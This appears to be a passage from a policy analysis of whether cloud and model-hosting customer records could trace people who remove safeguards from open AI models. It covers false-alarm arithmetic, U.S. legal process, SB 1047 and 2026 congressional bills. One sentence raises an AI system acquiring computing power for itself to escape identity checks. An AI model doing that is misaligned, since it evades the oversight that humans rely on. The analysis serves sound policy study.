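Customer records work fairly well when investigators already have an IP address, a payment or an account and ask the provider whose it is, but very badly when investigators search all the records for people they don't yet know about.

### Searching for unknown people

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people remove the safeguards from an open model in one month. Of these, 40 rent a GPU to do it, and the rest use their own or their institution's machines. Of the 40, 24 rent from providers that must keep customer records, and 17 of those 24 give their real names. The same providers have a million other accounts.

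An investigator runs a filter over all the accounts. It catches 90 percent of the people removing safeguards and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

17 × 0.9 ≈ 15 correct names

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 false alarms

The filter also flags about six of the seven customers who gave false names, but those names identify either no one or the wrong person. Roughly one in 655 flagged accounts has the name of a person the investigator is looking for. The Department of Commerce (2024) allowed 20 minutes for checking a new customer's identity. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 accounts would take more than 3,300 hours, and the reviewers would still have to find out what each customer had trained.

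The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Correct names | False alarms | Flagged accounts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 10,000 | 1 in 655 |
| The filter misses nobody | 17 | 10,000 | 1 in 589 |
| All 24 customers give true names | 22 | 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| All 100 people rent from covered providers under true names | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Ten times as many people remove safeguards | 153 | 10,000 | 1 in 66 |
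| The filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent | 15 | 1,000 | 1 in 66 |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.01 percent | 15 | 100 | 1 in 8 |

Better identity checks could achieve the conditions in the third row and, with much wider coverage, some of those in the fourth, but neither would make the search workable. The false-alarm rate matters most because it applies to a million accounts, while the other percentages apply to a hundred people at most. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one account in 65,000.

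The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic. A provider can at best tell from its measurements that a customer was training something, so a filter based on those measurements would also flag harmless fine-tuning. If 5 percent of the million accounts fine-tuned a model that month, a perfect detector of fine-tuning would raise 50,000 false alarms. Egler and colleagues' AI auditor could read the training data, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent it still missed almost half of the harmful jobs.

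The first filter could produce a shortlist for a second test. If the second test were independent of the first and just as accurate, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and keep 14 of the 15 correct names, leaving a workable list. But it would need different evidence, which in practice means the customer's files. A company that rents out bare GPUs normally doesn't read those files or keep them after the customer leaves.

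Knowing more about the job shortens the list of suspects, but the right person may still not be on it. Suppose the investigator wants to find the maker of an altered model that appeared online on 12 March. The model's size and the date might narrow the million accounts to 20,000 that rented a suitable GPU in the week before, and the filter would then flag about 200 of them. But on the numbers above, there is only a 15 percent chance that the maker rented from a covered provider, gave a true name and set off the filter, so the investigator would probably check all 200 names without finding the right one.

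Providers also take a legal risk if they hand over such a list unasked. The Bank Secrecy Act protects banks that report suspicious customers, and ITIF points out that cloud providers have no equivalent protection.

### Starting from a lead

If the investigator knows the IP address from which somebody uploaded the model, and the address belongs to a cloud company, the company can look up which customer had that machine at that time. In the example, 17 of the 24 customers of covered providers gave their true names, so the name on the account is right about 71 percent of the time, compared with 0.15 percent for an account flagged in the search. The figure is higher because nobody has to look at the million other accounts.

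A false name is also less of an obstacle here. The account still has a payment reference, a phone number and the customer's login IP addresses, and each can lead to another company with its own records. Investigators can follow all of these leads when they have one account to examine, though they won't do so for 10,000 accounts.

The lead has to come from outside the cloud provider. A model-sharing site may have logged the upload, or a victim may have kept a threatening message. In the Wisconsin case, Instagram supplied the lead and an internet provider's records linked it to a house. A person who alters a model and uses it quietly may never leave a lead.

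#### Retention

Leads often arrive months after the event, and cloud companies reassign IP addresses between customers. An address is therefore useful only if the company still has a record of who held it when the event happened.

If someone uploads a model in January and the police learn of it in November, a provider covered by India's rules or the 2024 American proposal would still have the customer's details, though perhaps not its system logs. Without such a rule, what remains depends on how long the provider chooses to keep its records. Early deletion makes short jobs the hardest to trace, because someone who rents one GPU for an evening may leave a single entry rather than the series of invoices a year-long customer leaves.

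#### Legal process

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act governs how investigators obtain these records. With a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval, they can get a customer's name, address, means of payment, session times and assigned IP addresses. They generally need a court order for more detailed records of use and a warrant for stored files. They can tell a provider to preserve its records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they obtain the subpoena, order or warrant. If the provider is foreign, they may have to go through its government, which can take months. They also need a suspected offence to investigate, and removing an open model's safeguards is not in itself a federal crime.

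#### Two investigations

In July 2018 American prosecutors indicted 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party. According to the indictment, the hackers used money from one account at a cryptocurrency service to rent a virtual server and pay for a website that published stolen emails. They registered the server with an email address created for the operation. They also used that address to register a link-shortening account, which one named officer allegedly used to send deceptive emails to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign.

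The server's registration did not need to contain a true name to be useful, because it connected the payment to the emails. The indictment doesn't explain how prosecutors linked the accounts to a named officer, and intelligence agencies may have supplied that information. No trial has tested the allegations.

The second case depended on a single log entry. Nickolas Sharp, a developer at the network-equipment company Ubiquiti, stole data from his employer's cloud accounts in December 2020 and then demanded almost $2 million while posing as an outside hacker. He had hidden his IP address, but his home internet connection failed briefly during the theft, and a log recorded his real address. Prosecutors said he had also changed how long the company kept some logs. He pleaded guilty and received a six-year sentence in 2023.

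Both cases involved crimes with a victim who wanted answers. Investigators had a reason to ask for the records and a specific lead to compare them with. Tracing someone who altered an open model would work the same way, provided the model was linked to a crime and left a similar lead.

### Two schemes for the largest customers

The identity scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 would collect far more information than the Department of Commerce later asked for, but from far fewer customers. A provider would estimate each customer's total operations by multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed. It would warn customers as they approached the threshold for total operations, for example at 50 and 80 percent, and cut off access at the threshold if the identity checks were incomplete.

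The provider would check a company's directors, key personnel and beneficial owners, including their dates of birth, home addresses and government identification numbers. The customer would also outline what the computing was for. If its later use looked different, such as training a model when it had declared it was running a finished one, the provider would review it again.

Egan and Heim expected people to split large jobs into smaller ones to stay under the threshold, as some bank customers do with cash deposits. They therefore wanted providers to share information about customers, possibly through a technique that finds the names two companies' lists have in common without revealing the rest. Competition law might restrict such sharing, so they asked the government for guidance.

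All of this depends on customers falling into two groups, as expected, with one using very little compute, the other an enormous amount, and few in between. That split is a good reason to think a high threshold would catch the right companies, but it also puts people who fine-tune open models firmly in the first group. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, one of the models proposed for setting the threshold, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly five million times as many as it takes to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a company's documents in three GPU-hours, so nobody would need to split the job to escape notice.

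Egan and Heim's paper also suggests combining their scheme with Trump's 2021 order on foreign accounts to create two tiers, with "light touch" checks for all customers and full checks only for the largest. This idea is much closer to the problem of identifying who fine-tunes or runs open models, but the paper does not specify what the light checks would involve.

California came close to enacting a version of the upper tier. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill still shows what legislators were prepared to require of cloud companies.

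The duties applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", meaning machines joined by a fast network with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That takes about 100,000 H100s. When a customer used enough of this capacity to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment, email address, telephone number and business purpose;
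- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

Unlike the federal proposal, SB 1047 did not distinguish between Americans and foreigners. The maximum penalty for an operator was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, up to a limit of $10 million for related violations.

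The bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The three-GPU-hour job costs about $9. The bill's definition of changes made to a model after training explicitly mentioned the removal of safeguards. The bill required the original developer to take reasonable care over that risk, but it did not require the cloud operator to look for it.

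Even for covered customers, a privacy provision would have let operators require corporate contact details from companies instead of information identifying a particular person. That is a sensible way to avoid collecting personal data, but an investigator looking for the engineer who ran a job would have had to continue the search at the company.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. California's later frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, places no duties on cluster operators.

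### Proposals in Congress

The members of Congress who took up cloud identity checks in 2026 were mainly concerned with China. The broadest text is a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), dated 11 January and written for Congressman Josh Gottheimer. It would have the Department of Commerce require American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and to notify the intelligence community and the federal cybersecurity agency if anyone associated with a "specified foreign entity" was using their services. The department would have 180 days to write the regulations, and would then report to Congress each year on how customers used the services and what share of them were specified foreign entities.

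The draft's title refers to training AI models, but the duty to verify identity has no compute threshold and doesn't depend on what the customer runs. Providers would have to identify a foreigner who rented one GPU for three hours, but the duty wouldn't cover American customers. The draft doesn't say which details providers must collect or how long they must keep them. The regulations that set those requirements would determine whether the record was of any use a year later.

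In June, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which went to the Judiciary Committee. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) explains that companies generally may not give customers' records to the government, even when they suspect that a foreign adversary is using their machines. The bill would let them voluntarily report such suspicions to the Department of Commerce. Moolenaar said in the same press release that the bill would require companies to verify their users' identities. That doesn't match the release's description of the bill or the bill's official title, which mentions only exceptions for notifying the government.

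In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on remote use of chips. Two Republicans and two Democrats are behind the Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The definition of remote access quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* covers only use by a foreign person that the Secretary of Commerce thinks could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, so renting one H100 for an evening is unlikely to qualify.

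Identity checks could still follow from it. Crowell & Moring expect that, to comply, cloud companies will need to verify customers and have documents for individual transactions. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that keeping Chinese companies off American chips requires know-your-customer controls at cloud providers. Such controls would probably focus on a customer's nationality and ownership, like the November 2026 export rule.

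| Scheme | Whom it would identify | Would it register a three-GPU-hour job? |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, main scheme | Customers using as much compute as a leading model of 2023 | No |
| Egan and Heim, lower tier | All customers, in some way not yet specified | The customer, but not the job |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Customers with enough compute to train a covered model | No |
| Gottheimer's January draft | Foreign customers of American providers | The customer, if foreign, but not the job |
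| Cloud Security Act | Nobody, though providers could report suspicions | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Nobody, unless the department wrote further rules | No |

### Rules designed for small jobs

None of these schemes was written to find people who alter open models. A rule designed for that purpose could take several forms, which fail in different ways.

#### A lower compute threshold

The obvious change is to keep Egan and Heim's approach but lower the threshold. The table converts possible thresholds into time on one H100, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and a price of $3.10 an hour.

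| Threshold | Time on one H100 | Cost | Who would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 694,000 hours | $2.2 million | A company training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch |
| 10^22 | 6,940 hours | $21,500 | A company with a large fine-tuning project |
| 10^21 | 29 days | $2,150 | Anyone who keeps one H100 for a month |
| 10^20 | 69 hours | $215 | The makers of Sky-T1, but not those of s1 |
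| 10^18 | 42 minutes | $2 | Almost everyone who rents a data-centre GPU |

The threshold would have to be below about 4 × 10^18 to register the three-GPU-hour job, and at that level it would cover almost every customer. A somewhat higher threshold would still cover customers such as film studios, because the provider counts chip-hours without knowing what the chips did. It would also lose the gap between small and large customers that made the original scheme practical, because many customers spend slightly more or slightly less than $215.

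A threshold around 10^21 might still help find people who run altered models. Somebody who keeps a model available on one H100 all month would reach it, though the fine-tuning that produced the model would not. It would be better at identifying a fraud operation with several GPUs than a hobbyist. The loss of privacy would be moderate, since occasional users would stay anonymous, but small providers would have to track each customer's use and stop people at the threshold to check their identity. Customers could avoid the check by dividing their use between providers, and detecting that would require small competitors to share customer data.

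#### Identity checks for every GPU customer

A government could drop the threshold and require a verified identity from everyone who rents a data-centre GPU, including Americans. This would fill the largest gap in the 2024 proposal. The rule's scope would also be easier to define. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the proposal's definition of cloud services was vague enough to cover blog hosting, photo storage and virtual private networks. A rule limited to data-centre GPUs would not apply to any of those services.

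The gain would be in attribution. Suppose mandatory checks raised the number of true names in the example from 17 to 22 out of 24. An investigator with a lead would then find the right person more than nine times in ten. But if the checks drove six of the 24 to a foreign provider or their own hardware, and the rest gave true names at the new rate, the total would fall to between 16 and 17. The records would be more accurate, but they would identify no more people than before. Customers with something to hide would also be more likely to leave.

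Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that a customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system could not acquire computing power for itself. That possibility has become less remote since 2023.

The costs would fall on a very large number of harmless customers. At the department's estimate of $39 a check, verifying a customer would cost more than four times as much as the three-GPU-hour job. Automated checks are cheaper, but ITIF warned that many countries have no widely used electronic identity, which leaves providers judging scanned documents in dozens of languages. One provider estimated that setting up a program would cost $1 million. A small company would need to sell about 320,000 hours of H100 rental to bring in that much revenue. Exempting small companies would save them the money, but anyone avoiding the checks could then rent from them. Companies could split the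 cost by sharing one verification service, but a breach of that service would expose all their customers.

Stricter checks can also harm people who never rent a GPU. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes the president's telecommunications advisers as expecting the trade in stolen identities to grow with demand from attackers. The records would then list people whose identities were stolen as the customers.

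#### A stated purpose of use

Asking customers what they intend to do takes little effort, and Egan and Heim included it, as did the California Legislature. The provider can check a big customer's answer against a contract and months of activity. But an honest answer from a small customer, such as "fine-tuning", wouldn't show whether the job was harmful. Egan and Heim acknowledge that such statements are hard to verify even for large jobs.

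The main benefit of asking customers what a job is for would come later, in an investigation. If a customer declared graphics rendering and an investigator could show that the customer had trained a model, the false answer would be some evidence of intent and would let the provider close the account. The provider would have to ask before each job, not only at sign-up as in India.

Small providers could add the question in a day. How much privacy customers lose depends on how much detail it demands, because a start-up may not want to describe an unreleased product and a researcher may not want to name a sensitive subject. Few customers would switch providers over one question, but that is largely because they can give any answer they like.

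#### Duties on managed fine-tuning services

A rule could require a managed service such as Tinker to verify each customer's identity and record each job, including the model, the date and a fingerprint of the finished weights. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If a fine-tuned model was used in a crime, an investigator could compare its fingerprint with the service's records and find the account with almost no risk of a false match.

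This would record far more detail about the three-GPU-hour job than any check on bare GPUs, and the service would not have to keep the training data. The match would fail if somebody compressed or altered the file again, as distributors of altered models often do. The service could also keep the data or have an AI auditor read it, but hospitals and companies would then have to trust the service with the contents of every job for years.

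The rule would be a modest burden for a small service, which has to track its customers' jobs anyway. The rule's serious weakness is that anyone able to use standard fine-tuning software could switch to a bare GPU, which does the same work for about $9. It would mostly record people who had no reason to avoid it, along with some who were careless or lacked the skill to manage without the service.

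#### Duties on model-hosting sites

The measures discussed so far depend on where the computation happened. A rule for sites such as Hugging Face would apply when somebody publishes the resulting model, so it could identify people who did the work on a gaming card at home or on a university cluster.

It would also involve far fewer people. The survey of altered models on Hugging Face found 1,303 accounts publishing them, compared with the million accounts in the example above. Many publishers openly label these models as uncensored, and the site can download a doubtful one and test whether it refuses dangerous requests, though a model that refuses little may have had few safeguards originally. A search is therefore realistic here, unlike a search of GPU records.

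One version of this rule would require a verified identity from anyone who uploads a model, or only from those whose models fail a safety test. The other would require it from anyone who downloads a model. The download version would cover people who use altered models without making them, but it would require identifying the people behind tens of millions of downloads, most of whom are students, researchers and businesses using ordinary models. Its records would also be poor, because many of the requests would come from automated programs.

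Checking only uploaders is easier to defend, but it would still have drawbacks. Some people publish altered models to study how safeguards fail, and others work under governments that punish political speech. American courts protect anonymous publication to some extent, and a publisher might argue that this protection covers model weights, but the courts have not settled the question. A site run by volunteers would find it harder to handle identity documents than Hugging Face would.

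Publishers could respond by using a foreign site or sharing files directly between users, as people have long done with films. They would lose some of their audience, which may matter to someone who wants downloads but much less to a criminal group passing a model among its members. The rule would also miss anyone who alters a model for their own use without uploading it. To identify those people, an investigator would still need a lead from what they did with the model.
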